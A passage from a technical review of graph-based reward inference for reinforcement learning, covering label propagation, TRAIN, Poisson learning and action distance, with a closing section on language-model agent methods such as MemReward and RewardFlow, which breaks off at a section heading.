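
Once the weights are known, TRAIN uses ordinary label propagation. Let R_L be the list of ratings and R_U the list of missing rewards. W_UL contains the weights from unrated steps to rated ones, and W_UU contains the weights among the unrated steps. Each round computes

R_U ← W_UU R_U + W_UL R_L.

At the solution, another round changes nothing, so R_U = W_UU R_U + W_UL R_L. Moving the first term to the left and inverting the matrix gives

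R_U = (I − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL R_L,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the solution that Zhu and colleagues derived in 2003. In the four-step graph, W_UU has two entries of 0.4 off the diagonal, and the formula gives 0.71 and 0.29 as before.

Qu and colleagues argue that the rounds converge because every entry of W_UU is below 1, but that condition isn't sufficient. Suppose three unrated steps are linked only to each other, all with weight 0.5. Each step takes the average of the other two, so if all three start at the same value, such as 0.3 or 0.9, they stay there. The result depends entirely on the starting values, and I − W_UU has no inverse.

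The process is guaranteed to converge because each row of W_UU sums to less than 1. A row sum is the share of an unrated step's weight that goes to other unrated steps. If no row sum exceeds q, each round reduces the largest remaining error to at most q times its previous size. TRAIN keeps the row sums below 1 because it computes weights from exponentials, which are always positive, so every unrated step gives some weight to the rated steps.

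The condition also shows how slowly the error might shrink. If every unrated step gives 10% of its weight to rated steps, q is 0.9, and 44 rounds are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. If the share is 1%, the same guarantee requires 459 rounds. The matrix formula avoids these repeated rounds but needs a lot of memory.

The calculation converges just as reliably when the graph links steps with very different rewards, so convergence is no evidence that the inferred rewards are correct. Qu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that convergence keeps the inference error within a certain range.

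In TRAIN, each row of weights adds up to 1, so every inferred reward is a weighted average of the ratings and can't exceed the highest one. The appendix claims that it can, but the illustration there varies I − W_UU and W_UL independently, which the fixed row sums don't allow. If the raters never see a complete success, TRAIN can't give an unrated success a higher reward than the best failure they rated.

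### Working in slices

A dataset of a million steps would need a matrix with 10¹² weights. Qu and colleagues therefore cut their data into consecutive slices of 10,000 to 40,000 steps and build a separate graph for each slice. For five of the tasks, training on a slice of 10,000 steps took 3 to 13 seconds and used about 2.4 gigabytes of memory. A slice of 40,000 steps needed nearly 20 gigabytes.

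With slicing, a rating can't spread to similar steps in other slices. This may do little harm in their experiments, because much of the data records a gradually improving policy, so similar behaviour tends to fall in the same slice. Slicing also requires every slice to contain ratings. If 100 ratings were scattered at random over a million steps, about 37% of the 10,000-step slices would have none.

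### Results on simulated robots

Qu and colleagues tested TRAIN on 41 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open drawers and hammer nails. They also used five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: running as a two-legged "cheetah", running as a humanoid, walking, swimming, and balancing a pole on a cart. Each dataset contained one or two million steps.

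No person rated anything in the TRAIN experiments, although the method is presented as a way to use a limited number of human annotations. The labels were the simulators' true rewards for a random sample of steps. Most tasks used 10% or 15% of the steps, and a few hard ones, such as picking an object out of a hole, used 20%. That is 100,000 to 400,000 labels per task. A person who rated one step every two seconds would need about 56 hours for the smallest set and 222 hours for the largest.

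TRAIN had three main competitors. Behaviour cloning imitates all the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. Unlabelled data sharing (UDS) gives every unrated step a reward of zero and then reweights the data. Time-guided reward (TGR) trains a reward function on the ratings together with artificial zeros for unrated steps. TRAIN, UDS and TGR used the same offline learning algorithm after filling in the rewards.

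The returns for some of the Meta-World tasks, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Task | Behaviour cloning | TGR | UDS | TRAIN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stick-pull | 592 | 442 | 408 | 4128 |
| Hand-insert | 56 | 443 | 409 | 4016 |
| Push | 1983 | 2097 | 2248 | 4268 |
| Hammer | 2205 | 3898 | 2692 | 4532 |
| Faucet-open | 3660 | 4702 | 4671 | 4715 |
| Button-press | 1911 | 3301 | 3508 | 3435 |
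| Reach | 3209 | 4761 | 4581 | 4668 |

TRAIN had the highest return on 36 of the 41 tasks. On half of these, its lead over the best competitor was less than 10%, often smaller than the variation between training runs. On some of the others, the lead was much larger. On stick-pull, for example, TRAIN reached 4128 and the best competitor reached 592.

UDS did best on button-press, drawer-close and handle-press, and TGR did best on reach and reach-wall, all by small margins. Qu and colleagues explain that these tasks are easy, so the datasets contain many good runs or the successful movements are simple. TRAIN also had the best final return on all five DeepMind Control tasks. Its lead was large in walking but modest over TGR on the cheetah and pole tasks.

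These are strong results against the methods tested, but the experiments leave out two obvious comparisons. One is an ordinary neural network trained to predict reward from the 100,000 or more labelled steps, without a graph. The other is a policy trained on the true rewards of all the steps, which would show how much performance TRAIN loses by inferring them. UDS and TGR both use zeros for unrated steps, which is a poor guess where most steps earn some reward. The experiments therefore support using TRAIN over treating missing rewards as zeros, but they don't show that TRAIN needs the graph.

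The labels were also unusually well placed. With a random 10% of steps rated, an unrated step in the middle of a run has an 88% chance of having a rating within ten steps on either side. Copying the nearest rating in time might have worked well wherever the reward was smooth. That wouldn't work if a person rated a few complete runs and left the rest unrated. Qu and colleagues found that the inferred rewards became less accurate as the share of labelled steps fell, and that errors were larger for tasks with more complex states and actions.

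### When the state is a single block

In an ablation, Qu and colleagues tested whether separate distances for each part of the state and action are necessary. The table shows the returns on four Meta-World tasks, with behaviour cloning from the main experiment added for comparison:

| What TRAIN divided into parts | Hammer | Sweep-into | Button-press | Drawer-open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| State and action | 4532 | 2257 | 3435 | 4466 |
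| State only | 3158 | 1971 | 3145 | 2998 |
| Action only | 2185 | 1734 | 2576 | 2514 |
| Neither | 1034 | 665 | 1089 | 1727 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2205 | 962 | 1911 | 1769 |

With an undivided state and action, the return on Hammer fell from 4532 to 1034, less than half of what behaviour cloning achieved without rewards. Sweep-into and button-press showed the same pattern, while drawer-open was about level. Returns also fell on the DeepMind Control tasks, from 950 to 262 for walking and from 359 to 26 for the humanoid. Even with at least 100,000 correct labels, a poor measure of similarity can make the inferred rewards worse than no rewards at all.

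The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of learning the weights, because Qu and colleagues didn't test separate distances with fixed, equal weights. They also didn't test whether the links between unrated steps help. To test this, one could give each unrated step a weighted average of only the rated steps' ratings, which is how TRAIN already predicts ratings during training. This takes much less computation and might work nearly as well, because so many rated steps are close by.

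The experiments also included no mistaken ratings, which TRAIN would keep fixed and spread to similar steps.

### Spreading reward to speed up learning

Klissarov and Precup, in *Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), also spread rewards over a graph, but for a different purpose. Their agent already receives the correct reward from its environment, but this reward may come long after the actions that earned it, which slows learning.

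The graph's nodes are states, and its links join states that follow one another. A graph convolutional network computes a score Φ(s) for each state. Each layer averages a state's features with those of its neighbours and then applies learned weights, so two layers can carry information across two links. One part of the training loss fits the scores of rewarded states and of the first and last states of each run. The other part is the same energy as in label propagation, with Φ in place of the reward.

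The agent then receives the environment's reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state. Event2Reward adds progress scores in the same form, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In one small example, an agent could go left for a reward of 0.1 after two steps or right for a reward of 10 after 400 steps. With the added term, it learned to go right in far fewer updates under most settings.

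Because the network is a function, it can score states outside the sampled graph. Klissarov and Precup train it on recent trajectories instead of storing every state. Their system ran only about 6% slower than the standard algorithm it extends. It nearly doubled that algorithm's score on three navigation tasks with camera images and improved scores on most of the 20 Atari games they tried.

Qu and colleagues adapted this network to their own problem and gave it the same share of labels as TRAIN. It did worse than TRAIN on all nine tasks they report. On Hammer, for example, its return was 2933. They suggest that it struggles when reward depends strongly on the action, since its nodes represent only states. However, Klissarov and Precup didn't design the network to fill in missing rewards.

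Errors in the graph can do more harm with TRAIN than with Klissarov and Precup's method. Their agent still receives the true reward, so bad scores can only delay its learning. An agent trained with TRAIN has only the inferred rewards for most steps, so if the graph links a careful grasp to one that crushes the block, the agent may learn to crush blocks.

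## When spreading ratings over a graph misleads

Label propagation gives every linked step a reward, whether or not the graph suits the task. The rewards can be wrong because there are too few ratings, links join steps that deserve different rewards, part of the graph has no ratings, or the rater made a mistake. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

### Too few ratings

Suppose every step is linked to every other step with equal weight, and a rater has given one step a 1 and another a 0. The unrated steps all have the same links, so they all get the same reward x. In a graph of n steps, each unrated step has n − 1 neighbours, namely the two rated steps and n − 3 unrated ones. The averaging rule gives

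x = (1 + 0 + (n − 3)x) / (n − 1), so 2x = 1 and x = 0.5.

The answer is the same for ten steps and for ten million. It is also the only reasonable answer, because this graph doesn't show which steps resemble the good one. But graphs that do show this can give almost the same result. In *Poisson Learning*, Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) built a graph from 10,000 points scattered over a square and labelled one point 0 and another 1. Nearly all the other points got values very close to 0.5, with sharp spikes at the two labelled points.

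Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009) proved in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* that the solution approaches a constant with a spike at each label as the number of unlabelled points grows and the number of labels stays fixed. The result holds when the graph links nearby points and the points fill a space of two or more dimensions.

This happens because spikes add very little to the energy that label propagation minimises. If the reward changes by 1 within a distance ε of a rated step, the slope is 1/ε, and each affected point contributes about 1/ε² to the energy. The number of affected points is proportional to ε^d in d dimensions, so the total energy is proportional to ε^(d−2). In three dimensions, halving the width of the spike halves its energy, so the narrowest spike has the least energy. In two dimensions, this simple spike has the same energy at any width, but Nadler and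 colleagues found another shape whose energy also shrinks to zero.

In one dimension, halving the width of a change doubles its penalty, so the solution with the lowest penalty spreads the change over the whole distance between two ratings. A single chain of steps therefore avoids the problem and gives the straight line described earlier. This holds only if the links get shorter as the steps get closer together. If the graph keeps linking all steps within half a second of each other while the recording gets finer, the solution flattens here too.

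The random-walk description of label propagation leads to the same conclusion. With few rated steps, a walk takes so long to reach one that its starting point hardly affects which one it reaches. Calder and colleagues showed that most unrated steps then get roughly the average rating, weighted by each rated step's total link weight. If the step rated 1 has three times the total link weight of the step rated 0, most unrated steps get about 0.75, whatever they look like.

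Letting the fitted scores differ from the ratings, as Zhou and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because scores that spike at the rated points can match every rating with almost no penalty. In classification, a better cut-off sometimes solves it. Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two clusters and labelled two points in each. Dividing the nearly flat scores at zero misclassified 45% of the points, but a well-chosen cut-off gave sensible classes. Flat scores are harder to use as rewards. A rated grasp would get a reward of 1 and hundreds of equally good unrated grasps little more than 0.5, so the policy would favour the few grasps that had been rated.

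### Poisson learning

Calder and colleagues' remedy, Poisson learning, doesn't fix the scores of rated steps. If y_i is the rating of step i and ȳ is the average of all the ratings, the scores u satisfy

Σ_j w_ij (u_i − u_j) = y_i − ȳ at each rated step, and 0 at each unrated step.

Unrated steps still get the weighted average of their neighbours' scores. An above-average rating pushes a step's score above its neighbours' scores, and a below-average rating pushes it below them. Subtracting ȳ removes the constant that dominates the scores in ordinary propagation. *GLL* (2024), a method for putting graph learning inside a neural network, points out that the objective resembles the one with movable labels. But this objective multiplies each score by the centred label instead of penalising the squared distance between score and label.

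In the four-step graph from the previous section, the ratings 1 and 0 become +0.5 and −0.5. The scores for A, u, v and B are then 1.46, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.46.

Calder and colleagues tested the method on three collections of 60,000 to 70,000 images in ten classes, with each image linked to its most similar neighbours. The labels came from the datasets. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over 100 random choices of the labelled images:

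| Images | Labels per class | Label propagation | Copying the nearest label | Poisson learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 | 16.1 | 55.8 | 90.2 |
| | 5 | 69.5 | 74.1 | 95.3 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 1 | 18.4 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| | 5 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 72.4 |
| Objects and animals (Cifar-10) | 1 | 10.4 | 31.4 | 40.7 |
| | 5 | 14.1 | 40.3 | 53.8 |

With one label per class, label propagation was barely better than guessing and much worse than copying the nearest label. But the propagated scores still contained most of the information. With ten labelled digits, subtracting the flat value from the scores raised accuracy from 16% to 85.9%.

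The share of labels needed for propagation to work well depends on the graph. With 100 labels, ordinary propagation classified 70.6% of the clothing images correctly but only 21.8% of the Cifar-10 images. TRAIN's experiments used ratings for at least 10% of the steps, so they don't show how it would do with 50 ratings in a slice of 10,000.

Poisson learning would need some changes before it could supply rewards. Its scores aren't on the rater's scale, so a score of 1.46, for example, can't be used directly as a reward. This doesn't matter for classification, which needs only the highest score for each image. To get rewards, someone would have to convert the scores, preferably using ratings held out of the calculation. The method also gives every step a score of zero if all the ratings are equal, so it would learn nothing from a rater who marks only successes.

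Another remedy penalises the p-th power of each difference instead of its square. The penalty for a spike of width ε is then about ε^(d−p), which grows as the spike narrows if p is larger than the dimension d. This method reached 72.3% accuracy on the digits with one label per class, but it takes more computation. A robot's state may vary in many dimensions, which would require a very large p.

### Neighbours that deserve different rewards

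A gripper one centimetre from a cup looks much like a gripper holding it, but only the second has completed the grasp. Suppose the graph measures distance by the gripper's position, with a length scale of 2 cm. An unrated near miss, 1 cm from the cup, is linked to two rated steps:

- a successful grasp at 0 cm, rated 1, with weight exp(−0.25) = 0.78
- a gripper 4 cm from the cup, rated 0, with weight exp(−2.25) = 0.11

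The near miss gets a reward of 0.78/(0.78 + 0.11), or about 0.88. Even if the rater gives a 0 to another near miss at exactly the same position, the inferred reward is still 0.41. Unrated steps can't correct this error, because the same distance measure links them. Abrupt changes in reward and ratings that depend on earlier events also create misleading neighbours like these. TRAIN's ablation showed that a poor distance measure can produce a worse policy than ignoring rewards.

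One alternative is to count the actions needed to get from one state to another. A block's positions just outside and just inside a box may be a centimetre apart, but the arm might need 15 actions to lift the block over the wall. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) defines action distance as the expected number of actions between two states under a given policy, and estimates it by counting the steps between two states in unrated runs.

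They don't build a graph. Instead, they train the reward model so that its internal description e(s) of each state reflects these counts. For states i and j of the same run, with j later than i, the added loss is

(‖e(sᵢ) − e(sⱼ)‖² − (j − i))².

The squared distance between the blocks on either side of the wall should therefore be about 15. The count depends on how the agent behaves, so they use only recent runs.

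The method learned from 50-step clips that a program compared using the true reward. On a four-legged walking task with up to 1,000 comparisons, PEBBLE, a standard method, reached a return of about 400. Verma and colleagues' method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, which reached about 980. It also succeeded almost every time on a robot-arm task with up to 10,000 comparisons. For these results, the method combined action distance with a second loss, which treats the unrated runs as ones a person would like. Either loss alone also beat PEBBLE, but the two together did better.

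Action distance wouldn't solve the problem with the cup. If closing the gripper takes one action, the near miss and the grasp are neighbours again. Action distance shares this weakness with temporal smoothness, because one action can change the reward completely. It also can't properly represent irreversible events, because the distance between two internal descriptions is the same in both directions, while a glass can go from whole to broken in one step but never back.

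A more direct solution is to record the facts that matter. *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance* (Zhang, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes each state with a scene graph, whose nodes are objects and whose links are relations between them. An expert chooses the relations, and the computer stores them as a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the gripper is holding the ball. States with the same list form a group. The near miss and the grasp would differ in that one fact, so they would belong to different groups however close the gripper is to the ball.

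Their method DREF uses these groups to decide when to ask for a rating. It doesn't copy ratings within a group. For each group g it computes

average squared error of predicted ratings in g + c √(2 ln N / N_g),

where N is the total number of ratings, N_g is the number in the group and c is a constant. It asks for a rating when the current group has one of the highest scores. After 100 ratings, with c = 1, the second term is 0.43 for a group with 50 ratings and 2.15 for a group with two. DREF therefore favours situations that are unfamiliar or that it predicts badly.

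In simulation, a fully trained agent supplied the ratings. DREF did about as well as an agent that received a rating at every step, but needed 6.2% as many ratings to land a spacecraft, 1.6% to reach a target and 8.4% to put a ball through a hoop. In the tests on real robots, six people trained the robots on each task. With ratings at 17% of steps, DREF did much better at placing the ball than a method that collected ratings at random on half the steps, and it took about 45% less training time.

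These are large savings, but the agents also received the task's own reward. The comparisons don't show how much of the saving came from the groups, because the other methods requested ratings at random. A method that requested ratings where predictions were uncertain, without using groups, might also have saved many ratings.

Zhang and colleagues used the same groups to choose comparisons. They cut each run wherever a fact changed and, where possible, showed the rater two clips that differed in just one fact. This recovered the reward better than comparing random clips, with both simulated and human raters. With simulated raters, it also did better than comparing complete runs.

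One could also use the groups to remove links from a label-propagation graph, so that a rating never spreads from holding a cup to nearly holding it. The facts would have to include everything that affects the reward. If they left out whether the cup was full, a good rating for pouring from a full cup could spread to pouring from an empty one. But each extra fact leaves more groups without ratings.

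### A missing rating and a mistaken one

Suppose P, Q and R are three successful grasps, all linked to each other. A fourth successful grasp, x, is unrated and linked only to R. Two more unrated steps, v and w, are linked only to each other. Every link has weight 1. The rater gives P and Q a 1 but, by mistake, gives R a 0.

The rule for v and w requires only that they have the same reward, which could be 0, 1 or anything else. A program that updates the values repeatedly will return a reward that depends on the starting values. Steps v and w need a rating of their own. Without one, leaving them out of policy training is safer than keeping an arbitrary value.

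A weak link hides the problem without solving it. With the earlier length scale of 2 cm, suppose v is 6 cm from a step rated 1 and 7 cm from a step rated 0, while w is still linked only to v. The weights to the rated steps are about 0.0001 and 0.000005, yet both v and w get a reward of 0.96, which looks confident but is based on almost no similarity to the rated steps. A project can look for such regions by adding up the link weights between each cluster and the rated steps, then ask for more ratings where the total is low. Choosing steps to rate at random is less reliable, because if a cluster contains 2% of the steps, 50 random ratings have a 36% chance of missing it.

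Because x is linked only to R, the mistake at R gives x a value of exactly 0. The same would happen to 500 steps if they were connected to the rest of the graph only through R.

To let the ratings move, add the extra nodes described in the previous section, again with links of weight 1. The values of P and Q are equal by symmetry, and x always equals R, so the averaging rules become

2P = R + 1 and 3R = 2P.

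This gives R = 0.5 and P = 0.75:

| Step | Correct reward | Ratings fixed | Ratings can move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P and Q | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| v and w | Unknown | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The correct ratings of P and Q now raise R, and x rises with it. With ten correctly rated grasps instead of two, all linked to each other and to R, both R and x would be 0.83, correcting more of the mistake. But if R really had crushed the cup, its correct rating of 0 would also become 0.83.

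Ratings that a second person has checked should therefore have a stronger link to their extra node. A large gap between a rating and its adjusted value is a good reason to recheck that step. This won't catch a mistake that a tired rater repeats across a whole group of similar grasps, because the wrong ratings then support each other.

### When unrated behaviour can reduce the number of ratings

Even a perfect record of how an agent behaves may do little to reduce the number of ratings needed. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) compares learning from labels alone with learning from labels when the exact distribution of unlabelled data is also known. It makes no assumption about how the labels relate to that distribution.

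For example, suppose a grasp is good if its force is below an unknown threshold and bad otherwise. After some ratings, the threshold must lie between the strongest grasp rated good and the weakest rated bad. A learner given only the ratings could put the threshold at one end of this gap. A learner also given how often each force occurs can put the threshold where half of the grasps in the gap fall on each side, which halves the worst possible error.

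We can be 95% sure that the first learner will misjudge at most 1% of grasps after 300 ratings, and the second after 185. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for any smooth distribution of forces, no method can improve on the first learner by much more than a factor of two when the required error is small. In their argument, stretching the scale of forces can turn any smooth distribution into an even one without changing the order of the grasps, so a learner can't use clusters in the data to find the threshold.

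They found a similar limit when labels contain errors and when rewards switch several times along a line. They only conjectured that it holds for other kinds of problem. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) challenged the general belief that unlabeled data can only slightly reduce the number of labels needed unless labels and data are linked.

*Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) assumes such a link. In its model, the data form several regions, and the quantity to be predicted changes smoothly within each region but may jump between them. Unlabelled data help if they reveal boundaries that the labelled data are too sparse to show.

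The outcome depends on how wide the gaps between regions are. In three dimensions with sides of length 1, 1,000 ratings are about 0.1 apart and a million unrated steps are about 0.01 apart. Ignoring constants, there are three cases:

- With a gap of 0.3, the ratings alone can reveal the regions, so the unrated steps add little.
- With a gap of 0.03, only the unrated steps are dense enough to reveal it, so they can reduce the number of ratings.
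- With a gap of 0.003, neither can reveal it.

In the middle case, if the reward changes at most in proportion to distance within a region, the bounds suggest that about 316 ratings could achieve the squared error that otherwise takes 1,000. That calculation also ignores constants, and the proof assumes far more unrated steps than any robot could record. With n ratings in d dimensions, the number of unrated steps must be much larger than n^(2d), which is 10¹⁵ for 316 ratings in three dimensions. The result is more useful for explaining when unrated data help than for deciding how many ratings to collect.

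The two papers are compatible because Ben-David and colleagues allow the reward to change in the middle of a dense cluster, which Singh and colleagues rule out. Even when each class forms its own cluster, the emptiest place between them may be the wrong boundary. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, one cluster is wider than the other, and dividing the data at the emptiest point misclassifies 21% of cases, compared with 17% for the best boundary.

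In robot data, whether there is a gap can also depend on what the state contains. Recorded positions may change gradually from a near miss to a grasp, while a sensor that detects contact with the cup separates the two completely.

### Testing the graph on rated steps

A team can check its graph by hiding each rating in turn and predicting it from the others. It can then compare the average squared error of these predictions with that of guessing the average of the remaining ratings. If the graph does no better, the test gives no evidence that the graph captures anything useful about the reward.

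This test can also reveal a flat solution. Suppose a graph links every pair of steps equally and has ten steps rated 1 and ten rated 0. Hiding a 1 leaves nine 1s and ten 0s, so the prediction for the hidden step is 9/19, or 0.47. Hiding a 0 gives 10/19, or 0.53, so every prediction is on the wrong side of 0.5.

The other check is to measure how often strongly linked pairs of rated steps have the same rating. This rate needs to be compared with the rate for random pairs, which will agree about 90% of the time if 95% of all ratings are 0. Videos of strongly linked steps with different ratings are worth watching, since they may reveal a rater's mistake or a missing fact, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup.

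With few ratings, neither check is precise. If a graph predicts 16 of 20 hidden ratings correctly, a standard 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 56% to 94%. With 160 correct out of 200, it runs from 74% to 85%. Even these intervals assume that the predictions are independent, although they are based on mostly the same ratings.

Trying many distance measures makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. If two ratings are equally common, a measure that predicts them no better than chance has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right. With 50 such measures, the chance that at least one does this well is about 65% if their results are independent. The final test should therefore use ratings that were not used to choose the measure.

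The position of the ratings also affects the checks. If 20 ratings are scattered over 10,000 steps, few will be close together, so the checks barely test the short links that do most of the spreading. If the 20 ratings come from two runs, almost every hidden step has a near copy next to it in the same run, which makes the test too easy. Hiding a whole run at a time is fairer when the graph has to score unrated runs.

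Random ratings may miss rare events. If 5% of steps involve a near miss, 20 random ratings have a 36% chance of including none. The graph can then pass the test even if it gives every near miss the reward for a grasp. It is worth reserving a few ratings for strongly linked steps that differ in one important fact, such as a gripper beside the cup and a gripper holding it.

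## Graphs built from the runs of language-model agents

A robot's state is a list of numbers, so a program can measure how far apart two states are. A language-model agent's step may be a message, a call to a tool such as a search engine, or a click on a web page, and there is no obvious distance between two pieces of text. Some methods use a neural network to convert each text into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Others look for runs that reached the same state, such as the same product page with the same size selected.

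Embeddings can be misleading in the same way as gripper positions. The commands "delete the spare copy" and "delete the only copy" probably have similar embeddings, but only the first is harmless.

The whole run usually gets one label, success or failure, from an automatic check such as an answer key or program tests.

### MemReward: linking questions, reasoning and answers

In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied training when only some questions have an answer key. Their training set had 5,546 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and the main experiments used answer keys for 1,108 of them (20%). For each question, the policy writes eight answers, each preceded by its reasoning.

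The graph has separate nodes for questions, reasoning and answers, with three kinds of link:

- from each question to the seven labelled questions with the most similar embeddings
- from each question to the reasoning in its own runs
- from each piece of reasoning to the answer it led to

A graph network then predicts whether each answer is correct. Every node starts with the embedding of its text. The network's two layers combine neighbouring nodes much as in Klissarov and Precup's network, but with separate learned weights for each kind of link. If q is the resulting list for the question and a is the list for the reasoning and answer together, both projected to length d, the predicted probability that the answer is correct is

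sigmoid(q·a / √d + b),

where b is a learned constant. The network trains on runs of the labelled questions and stays fixed after that.

The policy then trains with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models that compares several runs of the same task. If a question has an answer key, each run gets its true reward of 1 or 0. Otherwise, the program links the question to the graph and gives a reward of 1 to each run with a predicted probability above 0.5. GRPO turns each reward into a training signal by subtracting the average reward of the question's eight runs and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. If five runs get a 1 and three get a 0, the signal is +0.77 for each of the five and −1.29 for each of the three. If all eight get the same reward, the signal is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

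### What the graph adds

The table shows the percentage of test questions that Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered correctly after training. The methods differ only in how they treat the 80% of training questions without an answer key.

| Treatment of questions without an answer key | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Self-training on the policy's most confident answers | 72.55% |
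| Left out | 75.67% |
| Rewards from an ordinary reward model | 75.72% |
| Vote of the nearest labelled questions | 75.97% |
| Label propagation | 75.97% |
| MemReward | 77.02% |
| True rewards (all answer keys) | 79.12% |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that MemReward reaches 97.3% of the score achieved with all answer keys. Training only on the questions that have answer keys already reaches 95.6%, so it is more informative that MemReward closes 39% of the remaining gap. They also compare MemReward with an ordinary reward model, a language model trained on the same labelled answers without a graph. This comparison is valuable because TRAIN's experiments had nothing like it.

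Label propagation probably did so little because of the shape of the graph. An answer node is linked only to its reasoning, and the reasoning is linked only to that answer and its question. The averaging rule therefore gives an unlabelled run the value of its question. All eight runs get the same reward regardless of answer quality, which gives GRPO no training signal. A vote of the nearest questions has the same weakness. MemReward's network avoids it by using the text of each answer. In one example, it assigned probabilities of 0.58 to 0.77 to five correct answers to a question and less than 0.05 to three wrong ones.

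MemReward also helped with other models:

| Model | Labelled questions only | MemReward | All answer keys | Share of gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 62.72% | 68.10% | 70.47% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 75.67% | 77.02% | 79.12% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 67.41% | 70.05% | 72.91% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74.62% | 77.62% | 79.39% | 63% |

The gain doesn't shrink steadily with size, but all four models are small by 2026 standards.

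The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved slowly with more answer keys, from 77.02% with keys for 20% of the questions to 77.95% with 50% and 78.64% with 70%. The paper doesn't report results for training on the labelled questions alone at 50% or 70%, so it isn't clear how much the graph still contributed.

### Is the gain due to better rewards?

Luo and colleagues report that a question's seven nearest neighbours have the same reward label 80% of the time. Judging by the network's accuracy, precision and recall on the validation questions, about 24% of the answers were correct, so two random answers would have the same label 63% of the time (0.24² + 0.76²). The embeddings therefore carry some information about reward, but less than it would seem from the 80% alone.

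Better evidence for the graph comes from a test in which the network learned only from general-knowledge questions and then judged answers to mathematical ones. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 71% for a network with the same inputs but no graph.

In another experiment, they tested robustness by flipping each predicted reward with a fixed probability while training the smallest model. At a probability of 50%, the rewards are random, whatever the answers. The model still got 67.09% of the test questions right, one point less than with the real predictions and more than four points more than with labelled questions only. On this model, most of MemReward's advantage therefore seems to come from something other than correct predictions.

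One possible explanation is that the extra questions reduced overfitting by cutting repetition, even though their rewards were random. If both versions trained for the same 410 rounds of 128 questions, the one with 1,108 questions went through its set about 47 times, and the one with all 5,546 about nine times. Rewards that are mostly wrong are still very harmful, since flipping 90% of them lowered the score by 21 points. A coin-toss control on the other models would show how much of the gain comes from the graph.

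The label budget is also larger than the 20% figure implies, because all the methods used another 2,217 questions with answer keys for validation, twice as many as the 1,108 labelled training questions. An answer key can be reused for any number of runs. The 1,108 training keys were used to check about 84,000 runs during training, and a person who rated runs individually would have to judge each of them.

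Almost all of these tasks require a single, automatically checked answer to a question, with no tools or sequence of actions. One small experiment used human judgements, but of chatbot answers rather than an agent's steps. The model had to predict which of two answers a person had preferred, and it learned from people's choices on 20% of the training pairs. MemReward raised its accuracy on 450 test pairs from 57.3% to 59.0%, a difference of about eight pairs.

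### RewardFlow: borrowing the end of another run

*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that take many actions, for example to shop on a simulated website. The environment reports whether each run succeeded, and the aim is to work out which actions helped. The program samples several runs of each task and joins them wherever they reached the same state. This produces a graph in which each link is an action that some run took.

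Let d(s) be the smallest number of actions from state s to an observed success, following links from any of the runs. The state's potential is

Φ(s) = γ^d(s), with γ = 0.9,

or 0 if no observed path leads from s to success. An action's reward is the change in potential, Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), much like the change in utility used with progress marks.

For example, suppose an agent has to buy a shirt in a particular size. There are two runs:

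- Failed run: search results → product page → wrong size bought
- Successful run: search results → reviews → product page → right size bought

The five states are the search results, the reviews, the product page, and the purchases of the right and wrong sizes. Buying the right size has a potential of 1, and the product page, one action away, has 0.9. The search results and the reviews are both two actions from success, so each has 0.81. Success can't be reached after buying the wrong size, so that state has a potential of 0.

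The last column of the table shows the scores from GiGPO, an earlier method that also compares actions taken from the same state. GiGPO scores each action by the discounted outcome of the run that contains it.

| Run | Action | RewardFlow | GiGPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Failed | Search results → product page | +0.09 | 0 |
| Failed | Product page → wrong size | −0.90 | 0 |
| Successful | Search results → reviews | 0 | 0.81 |
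| Successful | Reviews → product page | +0.09 | 0.90 |
| Successful | Product page → right size | +0.10 | 1 |

GiGPO rates the detour through the reviews higher than going straight to the product page, only because the direct run later went wrong. RewardFlow rates going straight there higher, because the successful run showed that the product page leads to success.

Before training, RewardFlow subtracts from each reward the average reward of the actions taken from the same state, then divides the result by a measure of those rewards' spread. If this measure is the standard deviation, the rewards for the two actions from the search results become +1 and −1, as do those for the two purchases, so a harmless detour gets the same −1 as buying the wrong shirt. RewardFlow also adds a separate signal for the outcome of the whole run, here +1 for the successful run and −1 for the failed one, which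 restores some of the difference. The totals are 0 for both actions from the search results, −2 for the wrong purchase and +2 for the right one.

A state with a potential of 0 may still be close to success. If a third run put the right shirt in the basket and then ran out of time, its last state would have a potential of 0, although it was one click from success. Feng and colleagues prove that missing paths can only make a state look further from success than it is, provided the program recognises equal states correctly. If no run succeeds, every potential is 0 and the graph provides no guidance.

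A lucky run can cause the opposite error. If an action leads to success one time in a hundred and one run happens to succeed, the state before that action gets a potential of 0.9, the same as if success were certain.

### Results on households, shops and puzzles

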